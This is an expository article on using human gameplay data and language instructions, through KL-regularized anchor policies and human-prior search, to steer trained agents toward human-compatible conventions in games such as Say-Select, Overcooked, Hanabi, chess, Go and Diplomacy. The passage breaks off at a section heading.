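# Using human play and language instructions to steer trained agents toward the conventions people prefer

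## Why agents trained with themselves and people settle on different conventions

Human-AI coordination is a field of machine learning that studies agents whose partners are people. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. In self-play, an agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. In cooperative tasks, however, it often produces agents that score almost perfectly with each other but fail with a person, because the copies have settled on signals and habits that the person does not share. One remedy is to keep the agent's play close to a model of how people play or to a written instruction, either during training or during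 the search it runs before each move.

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) isolates the problem in a small game called Say-Select. Alice and Bob face five numbered balls. A random number of them are worth +1 and the rest are worth -1. Alice can see the values, but Bob is blindfolded. Each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game by quitting. If he picks one up, the team collects its value and the ball goes back on the table, now worth -1.

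The obvious way to play is for Bob to pick up the ball that Alice names and quit when she says the same number twice in a row. The repeat works as a stop signal because the ball Bob has just taken is now worth -1, so Alice has no other reason to name it again. But the rules allow many other codes. "1" could mean ball 2, "2" could mean ball 3, and so on, with "5" meaning ball 1. Any one-to-one matching of numbers to balls works with the same stop signal, which gives 120 codes, and there are more in which the meaning of a number depends on the number before it. Alice and Bob collect every available point with any of these codes.

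Each of these codes is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that succeed only if the partners share them. Suppose balls 1 and 5 are worth +1, Alice uses the obvious code and Bob uses the shifted one. Alice says "1" and Bob takes ball 2, for -1. Ball 1 is still on the table, so Alice says "1" again, and Bob takes the repeat as the signal to quit. The team ends with -1, but would have earned +2 if both had used the same code, whichever one it was.

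Each shared code is also an equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If Bob uses the shifted code, Alice does best to use it too. The reward therefore doesn't push self-play from one code to another, and it doesn't favor the obvious one. Tie-breaking, meaning whatever makes an agent choose one of several equally good actions or conventions, depends on accidents such as the random numbers that start a training run. In two ordinary runs by Hu and Sadigh that differed only in those numbers, Bob learned two different codes. Each worked perfectly with the Alice from the same run, and neither was the obvious code.

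This weakness doesn't show in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a human opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that expects perfect play. When the players share the reward, the same expectation harms both of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. When the person makes a mistake, the agent expects 3 points and receives 7 in the competitive game, but expects 8 and receives 1 in the cooperative one. Coordination can also fail when the person makes no mistake. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the customs of human drivers whatever solution it might have found through self-play.

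### Removing arbitrary choices, or restoring human ones

Some researchers try to keep agents from breaking ties arbitrarily. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced other-play, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game with its interchangeable parts randomly relabeled. For example, suppose two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers, where nine are worth 1 point and the last is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, while other-play settles on the 0.9 lever, the only one that both strangers can single out.

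*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, at first a random one, while expecting sensible play from now on. With the random policy, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. Repeating the procedure, with each resulting policy as the next fixed policy, adds inferences about the partner one layer at a time.

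Both methods make independently trained agents more likely to agree with one another, but neither by itself supplies the shared associations people rely on. In Say-Select, only the label connects the word "three" with the third ball. Swapping the words wouldn't change the rewards, so other-play would shuffle them. Off-belief learning would start by treating Alice's numbers as noise, since a random speaker's words carry no information about the balls. The other-play paper's problem setting deliberately excludes meaningful labels and the "focal points" that people use to coordinate without a plan. Other-play can also fail to single out one policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes games in which several policies are equally good under other-play, and adds a tie-breaking function to choose among them.

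The other response is to use recorded human play or a written instruction to make the agent choose between equally good conventions the way people do. Either source can supply an anchor policy, which is a fixed reference policy that the agent stays close to. An anchor policy is called a language prior if it comes from asking a language model which actions fit a written instruction. In Say-Select, the instruction can simply tell Bob to select the number his partner says.

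The agent then weighs the Q-value of each action against the distance from the anchor. The Q-value is the expected future reward of taking the action now and following a given policy afterwards. The distance is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. A regularization weight, lambda, sets the penalty for departing from the anchor, in units of reward. When two codes have the same expected reward, this penalty can determine which one the agent chooses.

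### Copying people, and training a partner for the copy

Most methods that use recorded play begin with behavioral cloning (BC), which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action a person took in each situation. The clone can play the game itself, but more often it serves as a practice partner. Researchers then train a best response to it, which is the policy that scores highest with a fixed partner. Since the clone never changes, the learning algorithm can treat it as part of the environment, and the problem reduces to training a single agent.

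Carroll and colleagues tested this recipe in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points, as many times as they can before time runs out. For each of five kitchen layouts, the team collected around 16 games between people, split them into two sets and trained a clone on each. One clone served as the practice partner and the other as a human proxy, which stands in for human partners in evaluation.

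Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the plain clone. The best response to the clone did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one agent in all five kitchens. In three kitchens, the best response beat both self-play and a variant that trains within a population of agents. In the other two, it roughly equaled the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

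The self-play agents often failed in mundane ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everybody would circulate in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The best-response agent could lead or follow. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the pot, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever route the person had left free.

The human data may have mattered less than this suggests. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so practice with one might prepare an agent for a wider range of situations, even if the clone doesn't resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues did not rule this out but thought it unlikely, partly because population training should also have given that kind of robustness and did not help.

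The recipe has two known weaknesses. The first is that clones tend to play worse than the people they copy, especially where good play needs planning. The Maia chess programs learned from millions of online games and do not use search. Jacob and colleagues report that the strongest version, trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999, plays clearly below that level except in very fast games. They also report that Go programs trained on top players' games have reached only mid-expert level on public servers. An agent trained with such a clone gets little practice working with skilled partners.

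Some clones play better or worse than the people they imitate. The weakest Maia models seem to play better, probably because averaging over many players cancels out each one's peculiar mistakes. Another example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can score up to 25. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that a clone averaged 19.72 when playing with itself, compared with 15.88 in the human games it had learned from. The clone always played its most likely action, which removes many of the occasional blunders in the data. Small datasets tend to make clones play worse. For the clones in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), between 11% and 76% of Hanabi games with copies of themselves ended on zero points.

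The other weakness is that the best response learns to exploit the clone's errors. A clone has learned only from situations that people got into, and outside them its behavior is more or less arbitrary. If an odd move happens to draw a useful reply from the clone during the huge number of practice games, reinforcement learning will reinforce it, though the same move may baffle a person. Hu and colleagues trained a plain best response that scored 23.19 with their clone but 16.73 with 56 human testers of mixed skill. Part of that drop reflects the testers' inexperience, since two were newcomers and 17 called themselves beginners. But the agent still averaged only 21.21 with experts, who should have been much better partners than the clone.

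### How researchers measure compatibility

The self-play score is what an agent earns when it plays with a copy of itself. It measures skill when the partners share a convention completely, but not whether anyone else could follow that convention. It is useful here mainly for measuring any points an agent loses in self-play by being anchored to human play, compared with an unanchored agent.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs or methods, to see whether they can coordinate. The usual procedure, as *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) sets it out, is to train several agents independently and enter the score of every pairing in a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the remaining cells hold the cross-play scores. A wide gap between the two averages shows that each run has found its own convention. Results from the off-belief learning experiments by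 Hu and colleagues in two-player Hanabi show how far the scores can come apart:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents came from earlier work and had different network designs, so their row is only roughly comparable with the others. Still, self-play scores alone would not reveal a problem. Cross-play scores reveal one in the ordinary agents. But other-play scores nearly as well as off-belief learning in cross-play and about half as much with the clone, because agents can agree with one another on conventions that are foreign to people. In the other-play paper, Hu and colleagues described cross-play as an easily measured proxy for the potential to play with humans and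 treated a high score as necessary for it. That is reasonable, but a high score is not sufficient. In the same paper, one self-play agent averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with the same people.

Pairing agents trained with different random seeds may also be too easy a test, because runs of the same code share many small design choices that could push them toward the same convention. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes pairing agents from different implementations of the same method as well.

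Prediction accuracy is how often a policy's most likely action matches the one a person chose in held-out games. It is the most direct test of resemblance. The strongest Maia model scores 53.2% on players of its own rating, and the Hanabi clone scores 63.63%, both lower than one might expect. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because people choose different actions in the same position. The measure also counts every move equally, so a policy could match people on nearly all moves and still lose the game on the rest. It also tests the policy in positions that people reached, whereas in a real game the agent's own moves help determine the positions it faces.

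A score with a human proxy comes from whole games, and researchers can easily run thousands of them, but the score's value depends on the proxy. If the proxy is a clone, it may share errors with the clone that the agent practiced with, which would inflate the agent's score. Carroll and colleagues made this point about their own results, even though they had built the two models from separate games. Proxies also don't learn during a game as people do. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this learning narrowed the gap between their agents when the partners were human, because several people worked out the self-play agents' rigid habits and stayed out of the way.

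All the other measures are meant to predict the score agents get with people. That score is slow and expensive to collect, so samples are small. It also depends on who takes part and how points are counted. In the board game club test, teams kept their points after losing all their lives, while other Hanabi experiments score such games as zero, so averages from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

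A good score does not guarantee that people liked the partner, and some studies also collect participants' ratings. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts how often the cooks in *Overcooked* block each other and has participants rate the fluency of the teamwork on a seven-point scale. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played four Hanabi games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they had. Agents with higher cross-play scores did not reliably get higher ratings, although agents based on off-belief learning did well on both. Such direct checks remain rare, according to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), which describes a plan to have 100 participants play with four types of agent to test whether the cross-play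 ranking also applies with people.

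## How a small push toward human play selects a convention

In any one situation, let Q(a) be the Q-value of action a, τ(a) the probability that the anchor policy gives it, and π(a) the probability that the agent will give it. Jacob and colleagues look for the π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π, τ), where KL(π, τ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / τ(a)].

The sums run over all available actions, and λ is the regularization weight. The first term is the expected reward. The second term grows when the agent favors actions that have low probability under the anchor.

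A short rearrangement gives the solution. Let Z be the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, and define a policy

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ ln Z − λ KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies the anchor's probability for each action by a factor that rises exponentially with the action's value. When λ is very large, all the factors are close to 1 and the agent copies the anchor, while a λ close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest value.

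An agent can draw its action at random from π\*, or it can always take the most probable one, which is the action that maximizes

Q(a) + λ ln τ(a).

This greedy form suits fully cooperative games, where no opponent can take advantage of a predictable player. Hu and colleagues used it in 2022 to train a Hanabi agent as a best response to a model of human play. They kept lambda small because they wanted it mainly to break ties between actions with nearly equal returns.

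The two forms treat exact ties differently. Suppose actions A and B are worth the same, and people choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. An agent that samples from π\* will also play A 80% of the time, whatever the value of lambda. The greedy agent will play A every time, for any lambda above zero.

### The exchange rate between popularity and reward

Suppose people choose one action k times as often as another. The greedy agent picks the more popular action unless the other is worth at least λ ln k more. This threshold is 0.69λ when k is 2, 2.3λ when k is 10, and only 4.6λ when k is 100, because it grows with the logarithm of k.

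This explains why a small lambda can be enough. The penalty pushes the agent toward whatever people often do, whether that is a useful custom or a common mistake. But a serious mistake usually lowers reward a lot, while the choice between two workable customs makes little or no difference to it. With a small lambda, the agent can correct the mistake and still follow the custom.

Lambda is an amount of reward, so its size only has meaning relative to a game's scoring. Multiplying all of a game's scores by ten would require a lambda ten times as large to keep the agent's behavior the same. Jacob and colleagues point out that Q-values in Hanabi can range from -25 to 25, while values in their other games range from 0 to 1 or from -1 to 1. Their experiments include a lambda of 10 in Hanabi and one of 0.1 in Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players. If one action is ten times as popular as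 another, that difference is then worth 23 points in Hanabi and 0.23 points in Diplomacy. Although the Hanabi lambda is 100 times as large, its push is only about twice as strong as a share of the possible range. Even games with the same range may need different lambdas, because the strength of the push depends on the typical gap in value between the actions worth considering.

### A fixed partner and a partner who learns

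The effect of lambda is easy to predict when the partner's behavior never changes. Suppose the anchor is still 80% A and 20% B, and B is worth 0.1 more with this partner. The anchor gives A a bonus of λ ln 4 over B, or about 1.39 lambda. The greedy agent switches from B to A when this bonus reaches 0.1, at a lambda of 0.072. An agent that samples from π\* changes gradually, playing A 35% of the time at a lambda of 0.05, 50% at 0.072 and 71% at 0.2, and approaching the anchor's 80% as lambda grows.

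The result is less obvious when both players learn. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. Both playing A and both playing B are equally valuable conventions. Suppose also that both players have the same anchor, which puts 80% probability on A.

If one player chooses A with probability p, A is worth p to the other player and B is worth 1 − p. A's advantage is therefore 2p − 1. At an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, both players must use the same p, and it must satisfy

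ln [p / (1 − p)] = ln 4 + (2p − 1)/λ.

The left side is the log odds of playing A. The right side is the anchor's log odds plus A's advantage divided by lambda. The players take turns, each adopting π\* as a response to the other's current policy. Depending on lambda, the equation has either three solutions or one. When there are three, the outer two are the conventions and the middle one is a threshold. The pair ends up at A if the first player starts above the threshold and at B if the first player starts below it.

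| Lambda | Chance of playing A under convention B | Dividing line | Chance of playing A under convention A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.0001 | 0.46 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.41 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | does not survive | none | 0.995 |
| 1 | does not survive | none | 0.90 |

Without an anchor, the dividing line would be at 0.5. A lambda of 0.1 moves it only to about 0.41, so more starting points lead to A, but two players who already use B will keep using it. Convention B disappears only when lambda exceeds about 0.225.

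Always playing A has a better regularized score than always playing B at every positive lambda, because it is closer to the anchor. Its KL divergence from the anchor is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, compared with ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, for always playing B. But each learner compares individual actions given what its partner does now, rather than whole conventions. If the partner always plays B, then B is worth one point more than A, and at a lambda of 0.1 the anchor offsets only 0.14 of that.

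The greedy form breaks ties most cleanly for a single agent, but it is even less able to move two agents out of an established convention. Greedy players keep playing B until λ ln 4 reaches 1, at λ = 0.72. Players who sample switch at a lower λ because each occasionally tries A. That makes A slightly more valuable to the other, who then plays it more often, and if λ is high enough, this continues until both have switched.

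### Why lambda can start high and then fall

A large lambda removes the unwanted convention but also makes the agents play worse. At a lambda of 1, each player in the example still chooses B about 10% of the time, and the pair fails to match in about 18% of rounds. But lambda only needs to be large for a while.

Suppose both players start by always playing B, with lambda set to 0.25. As they take turns responding, the probability of A rises from 0 to 0.07, then to 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.38, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. Once settled, they fail to match in about 1% of rounds. If lambda then falls to 0.1, convention B becomes possible again, but the probability of A is far above the dividing line, so the players stay at A and almost never fail to match. Players who start at B with lambda at 0.1 stay at B, so the two runs end in different conventions only because lambda was higher earlier in one of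 them.

Game theorists call this path dependence hysteresis. They have studied it mostly with a uniform anchor, which gives every action the same probability. The equilibria of the regularized game are then called quantal response equilibria, and they model people who make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a single branch of these equilibria that starts at completely random play and leads to one ordinary equilibrium as the randomness disappears, so following the branch is a way to select an equilibrium.

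Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give a two-player example in which a parameter called temperature plays the role of lambda. The players' payoffs are 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, and 5 and 4 if both choose the second. They begin near the second convention, with the first player choosing the first action 5% of the time. The first player's temperature rises until only one equilibrium remains, then returns to its original value. Afterward, the first player chooses the first action 99.7% of the time.

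Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, obtain similar jumps by changing taxes instead of temperatures, because a tax shrinks a player's payoffs, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. They also warn that a small disturbance can push a system off a branch when it is close to the edge, and that the system may not return when the disturbance ends. An agent trained with a lambda close to a critical value could therefore change convention for no obvious reason.

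With a human anchor, the branch in the two-convention game begins at the anchor's 80% rather than at 50%, and it leads to A. So lowering lambda in stages from a high value, and letting the players settle at each stage, takes them to the convention people favor. In their work on written instructions, Hu and Sadigh lower lambda during training.

The branch can lead to the human convention even when another one pays more. Suppose that matching on B paid 3 points and matching on A still paid 1. With a partner who follows the anchor, A would earn 0.8 points on average and B would earn 0.6. Players who start at the anchor would therefore move toward A and end up with a third of the possible score. In this game, that happens whenever B pays less than four times as much as A. This is the right outcome for an agent that has to work with people who use A, but its self-play score will look poor compared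 with that of an agent trained without an anchor.

In the two-convention game, the players would settle on A with no penalty (lambda at zero) if they started from the anchor, because A is already the better response to a partner who plays it 80% of the time. In larger games, starting from human play may not be enough. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that self-play from a human-trained starting policy still moved away from equilibria compatible with human play. A long game has many choices that barely affect the reward, and without the penalty, nothing keeps the agent from drifting on them. That is a reason to lower lambda to a small positive value rather than to zero.

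### Observationally augmented self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) gave the earliest full statement of the idea in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, without using a trained clone or a KL divergence. They considered an agent that trains in a simulator and then joins an established group. The agent has seen only a few examples of the group's behavior, each a situation and the action someone took in it. These are too few to learn a good policy by imitation. But Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group's members already play some equilibrium, and a game has far fewer equilibria than policies, so a few observations may be enough to identify which equilibrium the group plays.

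In principle, one could search through all the equilibria for the one that makes the observations most likely. That is impractical in a game of any size, so their method adds the observations to ordinary self-play. Each agent minimizes

−(expected reward) − λ Σ ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of situation s and action a for that agent's role. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign before lambda, which would push the agent away from the data if taken literally.) The second term penalizes the agent for giving a low probability to an action that somebody was seen to take. It acts directly only on the observed situations. Self-play has to work out what to do in all the others, in a way that fits.

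#### The basin of attraction

Their theoretical argument concerns a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's policy until nothing changes. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this procedure reaches it. In the two-convention game without an anchor, the basin of A is all starting probabilities above 0.5.

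Lerer and Peysakhovich start from a random policy, overwrite it with the observed action in each observed situation, and then let the players respond to each other as usual. They show that the observations never shrink the basin of the convention they came from, and that at least one possible observation would enlarge it. The proof requires that the best-response process always converges and that the game rewards conformity, meaning that if one player moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response does not move away from it.

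The proof has two steps:

- If a starting policy already leads to the convention, overwriting some of its actions with the convention's own actions brings it closer. Every later response is then at least as close as it would have been, so the process still reaches the convention.
- Take a starting policy that does not lead to the convention, and change it to match the convention one situation at a time. After the last change it is identical to the convention, so one of the changes along the way must have carried it into the basin. An observation of that situation would have done the same.

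The theorem covers this starting procedure, not the loss that the agents minimize in the experiments. Pressure that continues throughout training can create equilibria absent from the original game. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. If one agent must always choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. To avoid this, they suggest reducing lambda to zero over the course of training, though in practice they kept it at 1 and saw no sign of a problem. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), which builds on their work, also attributes the benefit of the observations to a larger basin of attraction.

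#### Three test games

In the first game, ten agents drive around a grid. Each earns 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new agents with observations from one group and placed each among nine of that group's drivers. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to make the newcomer drive on the group's side. Behavioral cloning on the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver.

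In the second game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go there. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 6,840 possible languages, and speakers and listeners from separate training runs could not communicate. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move, even with several hundred observations. Adding a relatively small number of observations to self-play produced listeners that did well.

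In the third game, some conventions are better than others. Two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid that contains two plants and a stag. A plant is worth 1 point to whoever steps on it, and the stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it at once but nothing to an agent who arrives alone. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting earns nothing until the partner has learned it too. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to alter the rewards to train partners that hunted. With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, agents trained under the original rewards often learned to hunt as well. They scored more than pairs that had trained together without observations, because self-play alone had been stuck in a worse convention.

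These experiments provide good evidence that a few observations can determine which equilibrium self-play reaches, but they provide no evidence about people. Every partner was a trained agent, and every group followed a single stable convention without mistakes.

### Missing actions and mixed populations

An anchor can also rule out actions. If τ(a) is zero, ln τ(a) is minus infinity, and the agent will never take the action, however valuable it is and however small lambda is. A cloned policy normally gives every action some probability, but a tiny probability can have the same effect. An action with a one-in-a-million chance is penalized by 13.8 lambda relative to one that people nearly always choose. At a lambda of 0.1, that is 1.38 points, more than the whole payoff in the two-convention game. The agent may therefore not play an excellent move that people rarely make. Lerer and Peysakhovich's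 method does not have this effect, because it penalizes the agent for neglecting an observed action rather than for trying a new one.

The same logarithm limits how much reward a player can lose by accepting the penalty. At an equilibrium of the regularized game, a player who switches to another policy cannot gain more reward than the switch adds in penalty. The added penalty is at most λ ln(1/τ), where τ is the anchor's probability for its rarest action. This limit is 1.61λ in the two-convention game. With a uniform anchor over n actions, it is λ ln n, a bound that *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) also gives. Jacob and colleagues prove a related bound for their search algorithm, which becomes infinite if the anchor gives any action zero probability. These bounds apply when one player changes policy alone, so they don't limit how much more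 the pair could earn by changing convention together.

Another difficulty is that the people in the data may not share a convention. An anchor with 80% on A could come from a population in which everyone plays A 80% of the time, or from one in which 80% of people always play A and the rest always play B. With the first population, an agent can do no better than to play A every time. With the second, it should watch its partner and switch to B if the partner plays B. A clone can distinguish these cases once the partner has acted, but only if its input includes the earlier moves of the game.

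Jacob and colleagues note that their Hanabi clone models the average behavior of all players in the data, and that an individual may do things the clone never would. Hu and colleagues make a similar criticism of observationally augmented self-play, which they think may fail to model partners of different skill when the data combine many players. Like Bakhtin and colleagues, they represent stronger and weaker players by varying lambda. This helps with differences in skill, but the simulated players all share one anchor, so varying lambda does not separate groups that follow different conventions.

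If half the population uses A and half uses B, the anchor is 50/50 and favors neither. The dividing line in the two-convention game is then 0.5, the same as without human data, and raising lambda does not help. When lambda is above 0.5, neither convention survives, and both players choose at random and match only half the time.

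## Search held close to human moves in chess, Go and Diplomacy

An agent can apply the penalty during play instead of during training. It takes a trained clone of human players, looks ahead from the current position, and weighs the results against the clone's probabilities. Jacob and colleagues named this approach piKL and tested it in chess, Go and Diplomacy, and more briefly in Hanabi. Chess and Go needed no new algorithm, because the search that strong programs use already includes such a penalty.

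### Tree search with a human prior

AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play, chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search relies on a policy network, which gives a prior probability τ(a) to each move, and a value network, which estimates the outcome of a position from -1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It explores one line of moves at a time:

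- From the current position, it follows the move with the highest value of Q(a) + c_puct τ(a) √N / (n(a) + 1). Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier lines that began with a, n(a) is the number of those lines, and N is the total for all moves.
- It chooses in the same way at each later position until it reaches one it has not yet examined.
- The value network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages for every move along the line.

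After a fixed number of these lines, called playouts, the program picks a move with probability proportional to n(a), the number of visits.

The second term in the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. If all moves were equally good, the search would eventually divide its visits in proportion to the prior. Differences in Q shift visits toward the better moves, and the constant c_puct determines how large those differences have to be to have this effect.

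Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, made this precise. They proved that the shares of visits approximate the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ, π), where λ = c_puct √N / (N + k)

and k is the number of legal moves. In AlphaZero, the prior comes from self-play, so the penalty pulls the search toward the program's own earlier habits. If a clone of human players supplies the prior, the same penalty pulls it toward human moves.

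Lambda therefore rises in proportion to c_puct and falls roughly with the square root of the number of playouts. A program that searches four times as long needs about twice the c_puct to stay equally close to its prior. Jacob and colleagues used 50 playouts and left out k, which makes lambda about one seventh of c_puct. (The main text of their paper has a plus sign before lambda and makes lambda grow with √N. The derivation by Grill and colleagues gives the minus sign and the decrease.)

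The KL divergence here has its arguments in the opposite order from the penalty in the previous section. The order matters little when moves are close in value. Suppose people play A 80% of the time and B 20%, and lambda is 0.29. If B is worth 0.1 more than A, the agent plays B about 26% of the time with the earlier penalty and 27% with this one. But if B is a blunder worth 1 less than A, the figures are 0.8% and 4.7%. Tree search is slower to drop human mistakes because this penalty becomes infinite if the agent never plays a move that people sometimes play. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty mattered less in their experiments than having a reasonable one.

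### Accuracy and strength in chess and Go

For chess, the team used three Maia models as anchors, each trained on about 10 million online games between players in one rating band. For Go, they trained their own clone on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from the next two years. They measured prediction accuracy without search and with 50 playouts. They also played 1,000 games at each setting between the clone with search and the same clone without it.

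The results for Maia1900, the strongest of the chess models, and for the Go clone were:

| c_puct | Chess: accuracy | Chess: score against the clone | Go: accuracy | Go: score against the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 50% by symmetry | 57.8% | 50% by symmetry |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
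| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With a c_puct of 1, search scores above 90% in both games, counting draws as half a win, and still predicts human moves better than the clone does. With a c_puct of 0.5, it plays better but predicts human moves worse.

The gains in accuracy are small, though well outside the standard error of about 0.1 points. At the best setting, search correctly predicts about one more move in every 90 in chess and one more in every 140 in Go. The gains in strength are much larger. A 92.2% score corresponds to a gap of about 430 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The clone without search sometimes sampled unlikely moves, which could have made it easy to beat. But when both sides favored their most likely moves more strongly, the scores at a c_puct of 1 were almost unchanged, at 92.9% in chess and 94.4% in Go.

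The pattern of the gains suggests that search supplies some of the planning that clones lack. With the best setting for each model, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for players rated 1100 to 1199, 0.5 points for those rated 1500 to 1599, and 1.1 points for those rated 1900 to 1999. In the top group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 points (standard error 0.56) in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. Stronger players and players with more time presumably look further ahead, so a model that also looks ahead predicts them better.

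Search also improved the probabilities given to less likely moves. Cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the moves people played, fell from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go.

These improvements depend on keeping the human prior strong. Maia's developers had earlier found that adding search with the settings of a standard chess engine made its predictions considerably worse. Programs trained only by self-play are even worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, an open-source Go program trained this way, which matched between 35% and 43% of the professionals' moves.

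Later clones have passed these accuracy figures, mostly through better networks and more data. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Allie, on 91 million games and gave it the full sequence of earlier moves. Without search, it predicted 55.7% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the best-matching Maia models on the same positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which is even more accurate. In Go, the release notice *KataGo v1.15.x* describes a network that predicts human moves at a chosen rank, or professional moves from a chosen year.

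Search still helps to predict very strong players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) left Maia-3 unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its probabilities using analysis from the chess engine Stockfish. In fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, it rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but Carlson had engine analysis only for that group's slower games, a small share of the total. The small gain therefore doesn't show that search is useless for predicting these players.

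### A game in which players need allies

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers. Seven players each command several units. On every turn, they secretly order each unit to hold its position, move, support another unit, or carry an army across water. Then all the orders take effect together. A player who controls 18 supply centers wins.

Support makes cooperation valuable in Diplomacy. A unit cannot dislodge another of equal strength alone, but it can with support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. The two players must then write matching orders in the same turn. In the full game they can negotiate first, but in the "no-press" version, which Jacob and colleagues used, players cannot exchange messages and can only infer each other's plans from the moves on the board.

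If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centers, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Players who finish a draw with 16, 10 and 8 centers score 61%, 24% and 15%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

Ordinary MCTS assumes that each player sees the previous move before replying. In Diplomacy, all seven players write their orders at the same time, and the value of each order depends on what the others write. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) handles this by simulating the coming turn many times. After each simulation, every simulated player shifts toward the actions that would have earned more against the others' latest orders. The paper's agent, SearchBot, drew its candidate actions from a model trained to imitate human players, but nothing kept it close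 to that model when it chose among them.

### How piKL-hedge chooses orders

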